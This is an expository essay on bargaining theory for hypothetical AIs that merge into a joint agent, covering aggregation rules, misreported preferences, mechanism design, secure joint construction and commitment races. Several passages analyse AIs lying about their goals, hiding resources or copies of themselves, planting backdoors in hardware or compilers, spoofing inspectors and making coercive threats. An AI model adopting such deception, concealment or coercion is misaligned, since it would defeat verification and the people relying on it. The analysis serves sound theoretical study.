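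The AIs could write the split into the joint agent as a fixed rule for this stock of metal. They could also draw lots before building it, with a 58% chance that it will maximise paperclips and a 42% chance that it will maximise thumbtacks. A reader of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes a procedure of this kind. It can reach any point on the frontier and always produces a coherent agent. Another reader finds it unsatisfying because the parties have to choose the odds themselves and the resulting agent doesn't embody their joint preferences. There is a separate dispute about whether a joint agent could itself prefer the lottery.

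Flat stretches matter less when resources differ. If there are billions of deposits, and they vary in how much better they suit one product than the other, the weights determine how nearly all of them are used. The joint agent is indifferent only about deposits for which the weighted values of the two products are exactly equal.

### Fixing the weights by formula

The parties could avoid bargaining by using a standard formula to put their utilities on a common scale and then weighting them equally. Philosophers and economists have proposed several such normalisations. Many of the arguments for them concern a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory fair weight, but the mathematical problem is the same.

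Harsanyi's theorem doesn't favour any of these formulas. Harsanyi later suggested choosing the parties' scales so that all the weights are equal, but, as Mongin and Pivato observe, nothing in the theorem justifies that choice. Any set of weights can be made equal by first multiplying each utility by its weight. Sen wanted a version of the theorem with a single set of weights for all possible utility functions, and *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) proved one. But this version takes the units as given, so an AI that doubled all its utilities would count for twice as much.

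The simplest formula sets each party's utility to 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. The joint agent must be indifferent between two options if two parties have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They measure how strongly a party prefers one option to another by the equivalent increase in its chance of getting its best outcome instead of its worst. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure is a normative judgement that does not follow from the parties' preferences.

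*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues that this formula gives too much influence to utility functions that rate nearly every option close to the best or the worst. In its example, Sophie gives 99% credence to a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to a theory that forbids all lies. Rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 1 makes a lie as bad under the second as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The paper proposes giving every utility function the same variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. It tentatively concludes that this comes closest to giving each theory an equal say.

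The variance depends on which options one counts. If the options are all paperclips, all thumbtacks, or nothing, both AIs' utilities have the same variance. If someone lists "all paperclips" twice, in two colours neither AI cares about, the thumbtack AI's weight rises to 1.15 times the paperclip AI's. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats this sensitivity to duplicates as a drawback of equalising variance. It concludes that no formula is best in every way, though the 0–1 scale has more of the formal properties it considers than any other.

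The table compares the formulas with the two bargaining rules in the square-root pie. The weights apply to utilities that run from 0 to 1, and the equal-variance row is calculated by counting every possible split equally.

| Method | Paperclip AI's weight | Thumbtack AI's weight | Paperclip AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on 0–1 scales | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Nash | 0.464 | 0.536 | 0.667 |
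| Equal variance | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.625 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.447 | 0.553 | 0.618 |

Small differences in weight lead to large differences in how much metal each AI gets, so the AIs would have good reason to argue about the formula. The two normalisations also leave out the disagreement point. If the thumbtack AI could keep 30% of the metal without a deal, it would refuse the 25% that equal weights on 0–1 scales would give it.

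## Why agents misstate their preferences: results from 1979 to 1983

Every rule in the last two sections starts from the parties' utility functions, which only the parties know. If an arbitrator asks two AIs for their utility functions and applies Nash's rule to the answers, an AI may get a better deal by misstating its own. Economists call this a distortion game. Each party declares a utility function, the rule selects a deal based on the declarations, and each party judges the deal by its true utility.

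### Claiming not to mind risk

In the square-root pie, Nash's rule gives the thumbtack AI only a third of the metal because it dislikes risk. If it declares a utility of 1 − x instead of √(1 − x), the two AIs look identical and the rule splits the pie evenly, which raises the thumbtack AI's true utility from 0.577 to 0.707. Smaller lies help too. If it declares (1 − x)ᵃ, its share is a/(1 + a), which is 33% at the true value of a = 1/2, 43% at 3/4 and 50% at 1.

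Crawford and Varian (1979) solved this game for a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. Kıbrıs (2002) explains in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that each party does best to declare the least risk-averse utility function it can, whatever the other declares, and that they end up with equal shares. The paperclip AI is already risk-neutral, so it tells the truth, but it loses a sixth of the pie because the other party misstates its preferences.

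The result assumes that nobody can claim to enjoy risk, but the thumbtack AI would not want to make that claim anyway, because if it declared (1 − x)³, Nash's rule would result in a coin toss for the whole pie, which is worth only 0.5 to it.

The other rules are no safer from misreporting. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the same lie raises the thumbtack AI's share from 38% to 50%. Under the egalitarian rule, a party can gain by reporting smaller utilities. For example, halving them would raise the paperclip AI's share from 62% to 83%.

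When the parties only divide a fixed amount of metal, such lies change who gets it but waste none. A joint agent, however, would keep acting on the declared utilities. Suppose it can stake the thumbtack AI's half of the metal on a coin toss that returns either 1.1 units or nothing. This is a good bet for a risk-neutral party, which the thumbtack AI claimed to be, so the joint agent takes it. The thumbtack AI's true expected utility falls to 0.524, less than it would have got by being honest. A party to a merger therefore has some reason to be truthful, especially if it expects the joint agent to face many such gambles.

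### Lying about several goods

With several goods, a party can also lie about which ones it wants. In the first section's example, one deposit is better for making paperclips and the other for thumbtacks. If both AIs are honest and value each extra item as much as the last, Nash's rule gives each the deposit that suits it, and each makes 2 million items. But if the thumbtack AI claims it could make almost 4 million thumbtacks from the paperclip deposit, when it could really make only 1 million, the rule also gives it about a quarter of that deposit, and it makes about 2.25 million in total. If the paperclip AI also lies, claiming it could make almost 4 million paperclips from the thumbtack deposit, each AI gets the wrong deposit and makes only 1 million items.

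Those two lies are not an equilibrium, since either AI could do better by changing its declaration. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied the outcomes when each party's declaration is the best reply to the other's. For a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the equilibrium outcomes include those of a market in which both parties have equal incomes and act on their true preferences.

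In one such market, the two deposits have the same price and each AI buys the one that suits it. The AIs can reach this outcome by both declaring the deposits equally valuable, then each asking for the one it prefers to break the tie. If the thumbtack AI declares this, the rule always leaves it with at least one deposit's worth of metal, so the paperclip AI can't get more than the other deposit's worth. The paperclip AI already has the deposit it likes better.

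So both parties can lie and still reach an efficient deal. But Kıbrıs notes that with several goods, no declaration is best against everything the other side might declare, and that manipulation can lead to deals that are not Pareto optimal.

### The revelation principle

A procedure is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. Nash's rule is not incentive-compatible, but there are countless other procedures, with more rounds, sealed offers or mediators. Roger Myerson's revelation principle, which *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) traces to papers of 1979 and 1981, removes the need to check each one. It states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, some incentive-compatible procedure produces the same outcome.

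To see why, suppose a mediator privately asks both parties for their true preferences, works out what each would have done in the original game, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original game, so it wasn't in equilibrium. For the single pie, the counterpart of Nash's rule that gives neither AI a reason to lie is a mediator who asks both for their preferences and then splits the metal evenly.

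The principle establishes which outcomes are possible, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* points out that the honest procedure may not be simple, fast or even computable.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, used the principle to prove that private information can make some waste unavoidable. One party owns an object and the other may want to buy it. Each knows what the object is worth to itself, but knows only the probabilities of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. If the ranges overlap, no procedure can meet all three of these conditions:

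- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Taking part is voluntary, so each party expects at least as much as it would get without trade.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient procedure would produce an average gain of 1/6, counting the cases with no trade as zero, and a buyer with value v would trade with probability v. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + Δ, could pretend to have value v and expect to gain Δv more than a buyer whose value really is v. To keep the higher-value buyer honest, the procedure must let it expect at least that much more. These differences add up from zero, so a buyer with value v must expect a gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers.

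By the same argument, sellers must also get 1/6 on average. Honest reporting therefore requires that buyers and sellers get 1/3 in total, twice what the trades produce, as the textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* observes. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the parties do best by giving up the least valuable trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that the object should change hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had studied achieves this. Each party names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 0.2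 in total.

About 44% of the trades that should happen fail in this way, but they are the ones that would have gained the parties least. The average gain is 9/64 instead of 1/6, so the parties still get about 84% of the possible gain.

Other probabilities can lead to larger losses. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best voluntary procedure always captures at least half of the possible gain, and that no larger share can be guaranteed in every case.

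In other cases there is no loss. For example, if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it has. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects what they will pay strongly enough.

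### What the parties to a merger can hide

AIs discussing a merger can hide their goals, as in the distortion game. They can also hide how strong they are and what they expect to get without a deal. They might change their goals before the talks, and a joint agent that keeps consulting its members would give them new chances to lie.

In the war example, if the thumbtack AI convinces its rival that it could expect 0.42 from war instead of 0.32, Nash's split moves from 58–42 to 53–47. So an AI gains half a point for every point it adds to its claimed fallback. But if the paperclip AI also exaggerates and claims 0.60, the claims add up to 1.02, so no division of the metal can satisfy both. If neither backs down, they fight and destroy a fifth of it.

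Strength is harder to deal with than other private facts because it affects how both AIs would fare without a merger. If the thumbtack AI is stronger than it looks, the paperclip AI will overestimate how well it would do in a war, which is its alternative to merging.

### What company mergers show

Companies face a similar problem when they merge. *Merger Negotiations and Ex-Post Regret* (Gärtner and Schmutzler, 2008) describes how Henry Silverman, the owner of the hotel chain HFS, acquired the discount-club marketer CUC International and only then discovered that it had greatly overstated its revenues. Gärtner and Schmutzler look for procedures in which neither firm would regret what it reported, even after learning what the other knew.

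Such a procedure exists if everyone knows what at least one firm would earn alone. The other firm buys it out for that amount and keeps whatever the merged firm earns. The seller gets the same amount whether or not the firms merge, so it has no reason to lie about how well they would fit together. The buyer gains only if the merged firm is worth more than the two separate ones. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because everyone knows what one firm would earn alone and the payoffs can depend on what the merger turns out to be worth. Brusco, Lopomo and colleagues also studied firms that can pay in shares as well as cash, in *Efficient Mechanisms for Mergers and Acquisitions* (2007). According to Gärtner and Schmutzler, that paper also found that efficient mergers are possible when the private information doesn't concern what the firms would earn alone.

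Gärtner and Schmutzler find that if both fallbacks are private, there is a large class of cases in which no such procedure leads to the right mergers. The merged firm's profits may show that somebody lied, but not who. The firms could deter lying by agreeing to destroy some of the profits when this happens, but only if they could commit to it. AIs could write this penalty into the joint agent, though an honest mistake might then trigger it.

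Private information can also attract the wrong merger partners. In *Weddings with Uncertain Prospects*, Borek, Buehler and Schmutzler analyse mergers in which weak firms stand to gain more than strong ones, so the weak firms agree to merge while the strong ones decline.

Suppose two AIs each control between 0 and 1 unit of resources, with every amount equally likely, and neither knows the other's amount. If they merge, they share the total equally and each also saves 0.1 on weapons. An AI with 0.4 units that expects only weaker AIs to accept will expect a partner with 0.2 on average. It would get 0.3 from the pool plus the 0.1 saving, so it breaks even. Any stronger AI refuses. Every merger would save 0.2 in total, but only the 16% of pairs in which both AIs have at most 0.4 would merge. Even then, an AI just below the cutoff loses if its partner has almost nothing.

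Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on who owns what. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two parties and two different kinds of asset. Efficient trade is possible if the assets are worth more together and each party owns one, because each will pay a lot to complete the pair. It is impossible if one party owns both. An AI with mines and an AI with factories may therefore find it easier to agree than an AI with both and an AI with neither.

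*Merger Failures* (Banal-Estañol and Seldeslachts, 2009) cites a finding that 43% of merged firms reported lower profits than comparable firms that had not merged. In the paper's model, a firm with middling private expectations may agree to merge and then make no effort, hoping that its partner will. If both do this, the merger fails. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because each firm wants to exaggerate the prospects to make the other work harder. A finished joint agent would have no partners who could shirk, but the AIs could still hold back effort while building it.

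### Proof instead of promises

All these results would be weaker if the parties could prove what their preferences are. AIs may be better able to do this than companies or states, because they could let others inspect their code and parameters.

AIs may also disclose their strength without being compelled to. The strongest gains by proving its strength, so the next strongest has to do the same or be taken for a weaker one. This continues down to the weakest, which alone has nothing to gain from proof. But this chain can break. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that in some settings, such as when a person decides whether to show an insurer a genetic test, voluntary disclosure can benefit the person almost as much as the best possible choice of what the insurer learns.

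Inspection may also reveal information that a rival could use against the inspected party. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a strong army and one weak point, which could be in either of two places. Its rival thinks the army is probably weak and makes a low offer. Inspectors could correct the mistake, but they would also find the weak point, and the rival could then attack it. So the strong country refuses inspection, rejects the offer and goes to war.

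DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each party submits a program that can read the other's program. The program reveals its party's secrets only if the other program is committed to the agreed deal, and otherwise punishes the other party. They prove that such programs can support any efficient deal that gives each party at least what it could expect if punished, including deals that no incentive-compatible procedure could reach. They wrote in 2023 that AI systems could not yet do this.

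Less disclosure is sometimes enough. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much a mediator must know about the total gain from a deal to make honesty each party's best choice, whatever the other reports. With two parties, it is enough to know that any gain lies between r/2 and r, for some amount r. The mediator can then promise each party the whole gain minus r/2. If r is 1 and the gain is 0.8, each party gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 must go to someone else or be wasted. To avoid this loss, the mediator must know the exact gain.

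For AIs, even a rough estimate of the gain would depend on both sides' goals and fallbacks, which may be harder to prove than how much hardware they own. An AI that offers a copy of itself for inspection must also prove that the copy is genuine. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the revelation principle to agents that can verify only some of their claims. The procedure must then deter an agent from combining a false report with a later private action. For instance, an AI might prove how many chips it has, lie about its goals, and keep a second copy of itself out of the merger.

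## The proposal that AIs merge instead of trading, 2008

On 16 July 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a short message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other speculative technology. He made the comparison from the first section, that companies have ongoing costs whether they trade or merge, but AIs that merge would have only the one-time work of building and checking the joint agent.

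To illustrate Dai's argument with invented numbers, suppose trading uses up 1 unit of two AIs' resources a year, and they discount the future at 5% a year. The resources they would use up in all future trading are then worth 20 units today, so they should merge if they can build and check a joint agent for less than that. If they discounted at only 0.1% a year, it would be worth spending up to 1,000 units.

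In Dai's design, the two AIs create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and physical assets. The post gives no argument for using a weighted average, but Harsanyi's theorem provides one. Dai added that minds unable to merge could each rewrite themselves to maximise the same combined function, if somebody could verify and enforce the agreement. Dai expected this to work just as well, but two agents that share a goal and choose separately can still get stuck on a bad outcome, like the agents in the first section that pick 0 or 1. Dai also predicted that a whole society of AIs may merge into one.

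### Secure joint construction

The post did not explain how the AIs would check the new machine. Dai also asked the list how superintelligent AIs could prove to each other what source code they run. Tim Freeman suggested a method, which Dai quotes in *Newcomb's Problem vs. One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009). To prove its code to AI B, AI A agrees to let a new machine replace it. Both AIs monitor the machine's construction and verify that it runs the code A described. A then shuts down and gives the machine all its resources.

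If B also hands over its resources and shuts down, the same method produces a merger. Dai later named the technology secure joint construction. With some additions from later discussions, the procedure has four steps:

1. The AIs agree on a design for the joint agent.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. The original AIs shut down, and the joint agent carries on alone.

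Nobody has built anything of the kind, and Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes the technology into existence.

While the AIs are discussing the design, either can walk away because neither has given up any resources. But one may stall because it expects to grow stronger, or misstate its preferences in the ways described in the last section. It may also propose a design with a hidden flaw. A formal proof that the program maximises the agreed function would rule out many flaws, but a program that meets this guarantee can still cause harm through its dealings with other systems.

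An AI could also cheat while the hardware is being built. A chip could contain a circuit that only one party controls. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, could add instructions that are not in the source. The AIs would therefore have to watch the production of the chips, the compiler and the measuring instruments as well, starting from tools that both trust. If one AI is much more intelligent than the other, it may be able to hide something that the other can see but not recognize.

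### Why a new machine may be easier to check

Dai said that checking a new AI "seems much easier" than verifying what code an existing one is running. A participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* points out that an observer has to infer what code a machine is running, because this is an empirical fact. An inspector could attach a debugger to the processor, copy the memory, reconstruct the program, and try to prove that it has the right properties, but the participant describes this as a hard, unsolved problem.

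Inspection is harder still if the AI being inspected controls the machine, because it could intercept the debugger's signals and send back false ones. Its program may also be impossible to analyse. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining from a program's code whether its behaviour has a given property. An inspector has to work with the program the AI already has, whereas two AIs writing a new program can choose one that comes with a proof of how it behaves. They also know the new machine's history from the first component onwards.

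If two AIs merge, neither needs to know how the other thinks, but each still needs to know what the other owns and whether it has copies of itself elsewhere.

Dai thought Freeman's method seemed to take so many resources that even superintelligences might use it only when the stakes were high, and he asked readers for methods that took fewer. One reader suggested remote attestation, in which hardware certifies which program it is running. An AI already running on such hardware would not need a new body for each new partner, but both AIs would still have to trust whoever made the hardware. Hal Finney, who had built a system with this kind of technology, replied that he was interested in it partly as a prototype for how an AI could prove what source code it runs.

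Another reader proposed relying on an AI's record of cooperation. Dai objected that the record doesn't show why the AI cooperated. If it only wanted a good reputation, it will cheat as soon as the outcome is private. Reputation is especially weak protection in a merger because neither party will need a good reputation afterwards.

### Handing over the resources

Suppose A and B are equally strong, with 100 units of resources each, and take turns transferring 10 units to a joint agent, starting with A. If the joint agent stays switched off until it has received everything, the danger is greatest just before the last transfer, when A has nothing left and B could use its remaining 10 units to seize the 190 unguarded ones.

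Dai's solution was to program the joint agent to act exactly as A would have if B fails to transfer its resources, and exactly as B would have if A fails. It carries out the joint plan only if both transfer. Suppose each AI starts with 100 units, and B stops when A has moved 50 and B has moved 40. B then has 60 units left, against 140 for A and the joint agent together. If B waits until the last turn to stop, it has 10 against 190, so cheating becomes less attractive with every turn. With this rule the AIs could even transfer everything at once, though small steps limit the damage if the rule fails.

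Counting units can be misleading, however, because B's last 10 units might be a weapon that could destroy the other 190. The AIs would want to transfer such assets early, but neither would want to go first. A party that had planted a back door in the joint agent would also have reason to behave perfectly until most of the resources had moved, because by then nobody could resist.

If both AIs have really handed over the computers they run on, the joint agent can switch them off, so neither has to wait for the other to shut down first. The remaining danger is that one of them has hidden something. In the war example, Nash's rule gives the thumbtack AI 42% of the metal. If it secretly keeps 5% of all the metal and the joint agent divides the rest 58–42, it ends up with about 45%.

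The joint agent can punish the thumbtack AI for hiding the metal even after that AI has shut down, because the AI cared about thumbtacks and the joint agent can stop making them. If the penalty is that the thumbtack AI's goal gets nothing, the AI gains by hiding the metal only if the chance of discovery is below about 6.5%. The parties would have to write the penalty into the design beforehand, and it would be harsh if the AI had made an honest error in the inventory.

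### Merging compared with reading each other's code

In a rival approach, the AIs stay separate but can read each other's source code before they act. Dai conjectured that the two approaches allow the same cooperation, and readers tested the idea with a simple two-player model. Each player submits a plan for both of them and a fallback strategy for itself. If the plans match, a joint machine carries out the plan; otherwise, each player uses its fallback.

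In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can therefore guarantee itself 1 by cheating. If both submit the plan to cooperate, with cheating as the fallback, each gets 2, and a player that submitted anything else would get at most 1.

More generally, the readers proved that the joint machine can enforce any outcome, including a lottery, that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone, and no others. Players who read each other's code can reach the same outcomes. In the example, these include a lottery worth 2.4 to one player and 1.2 to the other, so the players still have to bargain over the terms. Research on the rival approach, program equilibrium, continues. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld discusses programs that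 simulate each other and how robust their cooperation is.

### Paperclips and staples

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a case in which the weighted average fails. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each.

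Suppose a joint agent that tries to make enough paperclips has a 95% chance of success, and one that tries to make enough staples has a 94% chance, because staples are slightly harder to make. The table shows the expected utilities.

| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go for paperclips | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Go for staples | 0 | 0.94 | 0.470 |
| Make half of each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
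| Flip a fair coin between paperclips and staples | 0.475 | 0.470 | 0.4725 |

With equal weights, the joint agent chooses paperclips, and the staple AI gets nothing. If war would give each AI a 45% chance of reaching its goal, the staple AI refuses to merge on those terms. Both AIs would accept the coin toss, because it gives each of them a better than 45% chance, but the joint agent ranks the coin toss below paperclips.

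Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The joint agent pursues paperclips if the paperclip AI's weight is above about 0.497 and staples if it is below. The weighted sum for the coin toss always lies between the sums for the two pure plans, so it is never higher than both. At the exact threshold, all three sums are equal and the joint agent might flip a coin, but it would have no reason to prefer doing so, and even a slight change in its estimate of the odds of success would break the tie.

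Dai wrote that the AI with the lower chance of success should merge only if it gets close to a 50% chance. That figure suits AIs of roughly equal strength. If war would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance and the staple AI 30%, the paperclip AI would reject a fair coin, but both would accept a coin that chose paperclips with a probability between about 63% and 68%.

Dai concluded that two coherent AIs may refuse to merge into a coherent agent but agree to merge into an incoherent one. A second example, in which two AIs disagree about the combination of a safe, makes the same point about beliefs. Dai suspected that decision theory, which was developed for individuals, was too narrow for agents that represent groups. This suspicion bears on the later dispute over the independence axiom. Dai also came to think that cooperative game theory, which studies binding agreements, was a better guide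 to the joint agent's design than averaging, because only a cooperative solution gives every AI enough reason to merge.

### Flipping the coin before building the agent

The AIs can use a lottery and still build a coherent agent if they hold the lottery before building it, as in the earlier example of the 58–42 split. In the version that a reader later proposed for paperclips and staples, both AIs give up their power, somebody flips a coin they both trust, and a new AI maximises the winner's utility function.

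The AIs would have to hand over all their resources before flipping the coin, to a simple machine that could only read the result and build the winner's AI. If they still had their resources when they flipped it, the loser would fight, because it would expect nothing from the merger and would have a 45% chance of winning a war.

They also need a random draw that neither can rig. For odds of 65 to 35, each AI could secretly pick a whole number from 0 to 99. They add the two numbers, keep the last two digits, and build a paperclip maximiser if the result is below 65. As long as one AI picks at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other picks. Both must commit to their numbers before either reveals one, which cryptography makes possible. An AI that then refuses to reveal its number would have to forfeit.

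Vladimir Slepnev proposed a more general version, in which the AIs bargain over a probability distribution for the weights. They make one draw from it, and the joint agent uses the resulting weights permanently. The coin toss is a special case in which the draw gives one AI all the weight. In the square-root pie, the AIs don't need a draw, because weights of 0.46 and 0.54 produce Nash's split.

The general version can be better for both AIs than a coin toss between their separate goals. Suppose a joint agent has four options, worth (1, 0), (0.9, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) to the two AIs. Tossing a fair coin between the first and last options is worth an average of 0.5 to each AI. If the AIs instead use the coin to choose between weighting their goals 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.49 and 0.51, the joint agent picks (0.9, 0.3) in the first case and (0.4, 0.8) in the second. This is worth an average of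 0.65 to the first AI and 0.55 to the second, and neither risks ending up with nothing.

The draw also lets the AIs reach the flat parts of the Pareto frontier. Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, argues that merging AIs should always reach the frontier, since otherwise they could find a better merger. They would still have to bargain over the odds, and Slepnev thinks the hardest part is telling bargaining apart from extortion.

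## Power, threats and early commitments in merger talks, 2013 to 2026

Even if two AIs can build a joint agent that both trust, they still have to agree on how much weight it gives each of their goals. An AI can hold out for better terms if it would do well without a merger or could do its rival a lot of damage.

### Shares that follow strength

In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik argues that more powerful sides get better terms in a compromise. In his example, two sides race to build the first AGI, and the winner imposes its values on the future. A side that values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has a probability p of winning, expects 100p from the race and will refuse any compromise worth less than that.

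In Tomasik's example, the side that wants to preserve nature has an 80% chance of winning the race, and the side that wants to reduce suffering has a 20% chance. He assumes that if a deal gives the weaker side a utility of x, the stronger side can get at most 100 − x²/100. Nash's rule gives the weaker side about 33 and the stronger side about 89. Compared with racing, the weaker side gains about 13 and the stronger side about 9, because the stronger side loses little from its first concessions.

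Tomasik counts potential for growth as part of a side's strength. A small movement that expects to grow should refuse an early deal based on its present size, just as the founders of a young company may refuse to sell. Founders who refuse may also regret it. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Scott Alexander's 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks applies the same idea to a type of merger known as a values handshake. But the chance of victory doesn't always determine the shares. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser is twice as powerful as a staple maximiser, so a compromise based on power alone gives staples a third of the metal. If somebody then designs a staple with room for paperclips inside, the staple maximiser can offer to include some in return for more than a third. If each tonne of staples could hold half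 a tonne's worth of paperclips without using extra metal, Nash's rule would raise the staple maximiser's share to a half.

### The arms race that nobody runs

If shares follow strength, an AI can get a larger share by arming. In the war example, where the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning, Nash's rule splits the metal 58–42. If the thumbtack AI turned 2% of the metal into weapons that made the odds even, the AIs would split the remaining 98% equally, and the thumbtack AI's share would rise from 42% to 49%. If the paperclip AI then used another 2% to restore the old odds, it would get about 56% and the thumbtack AI about 40%, leaving both with less than before they armed.

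The reply is that rational AIs can account for the arms race without having one. If both can predict how it would end, they can use that result as their disagreement point and merge at once. In this example, war after the arms race would be worth 0.46 to one and 0.31 to the other, so Nash's rule would split all the metal about 57.7–42.3. Each would get more than it would after a real arms race.

This works only if the AIs negotiate before they arm and make the same prediction. An AI that expects to meet a rival one day has reason to build weapons beforehand, because the resources will already be spent by the time they talk. Secret weapons are also hard to account for in the terms of the merger. The rival can promise a larger share if an inspection confirms that the weapon exists, but an AI that even claims to have one alerts the rival to look for it.

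### Nash's threat game

In Nash's 1953 extension of his theory, each party first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and must carry this out if they do. The parties then bargain, with the payoffs they would get from carrying out these threats as their disagreement point.

Suppose two AIs can produce 100 units together and divide them however they like. Without a deal, the stronger AI would get 40 and the weaker one 20. A deal adds 40, which Nash's rule divides equally, so the stronger AI gets 60 and the weaker one 40. Now suppose the weaker AI can credibly threaten sabotage that, without a deal, would leave the stronger AI with 10 and itself with 15. A deal then adds 75, so the stronger AI gets 47.5 and the weaker one 52.5. Carrying out the threat would reduce the stronger AI's units by 30 and the weaker one's by 5, and the weaker AI gains half the difference, or 12.5.

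In general, each AI's share is half of the total plus half of the gap between its own fallback and the other's. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, each side in games of this kind tries to maximise its own utility minus its opponent's. The stronger AI therefore has reason to make threats too. The table adds invented payoffs for its threat.

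| Who makes a threat | Stronger AI's fallback | Weaker AI's fallback | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 20 | 60–40 |
| Weaker AI only | 10 | 15 | 47.5–52.5 |
| Stronger AI only | 30 | 0 | 65–35 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 52.5–47.5 |

Each AI does better by making its threat, whatever the other does, so both make threats. If they reach a deal, neither has to carry out its threat. But if the talks fail by accident, they lose a combined 95 units instead of 40.

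*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that threats can also leave a party worse off than if there had been no bargaining. Suppose the stronger AI could get 60 by itself and has no threat of its own. The same sabotage threat from the weaker AI would still leave it with 47.5, so it would do better to stay out of its rival's reach than to negotiate.

The weaker AI would lose 5 units by carrying out its threat, so it would prefer not to once the talks had failed. The threat works only if the AI has committed itself in advance to carrying it out. AIs may find this easier than people do, because they could rewrite their own code or build a successor that has no choice but to do so.

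### Racing to commit

If each side would give way once the other had committed, both have reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about consequences and ignore how a situation came about. They will threaten anyone who might give in, and they will give in to any credible threat unless this would invite more threats later. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, so the order doesn't have to follow clock time.

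Two agents can also commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the square-root pie from earlier sections, the paperclip AI would insist on the 66.7% it gets under Nash's rule, and the thumbtack AI would insist on the 38.2% it gets under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Their claims add up to 104.9% of the metal, so they would go to war over the extra 4.9%.

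Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may commit before they have thought enough. They would all gain by thinking longer first, but each one gains by committing sooner. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but people can't edit their own code to make themselves carry out a threat, and they usually have a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem is large.

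The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid a commitment race by refusing to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that the solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

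AIs that merge could make incompatible commitments through the successors they build. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands conflict. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the other has made a conflicting one, but a rival that knew this could safely demand more.

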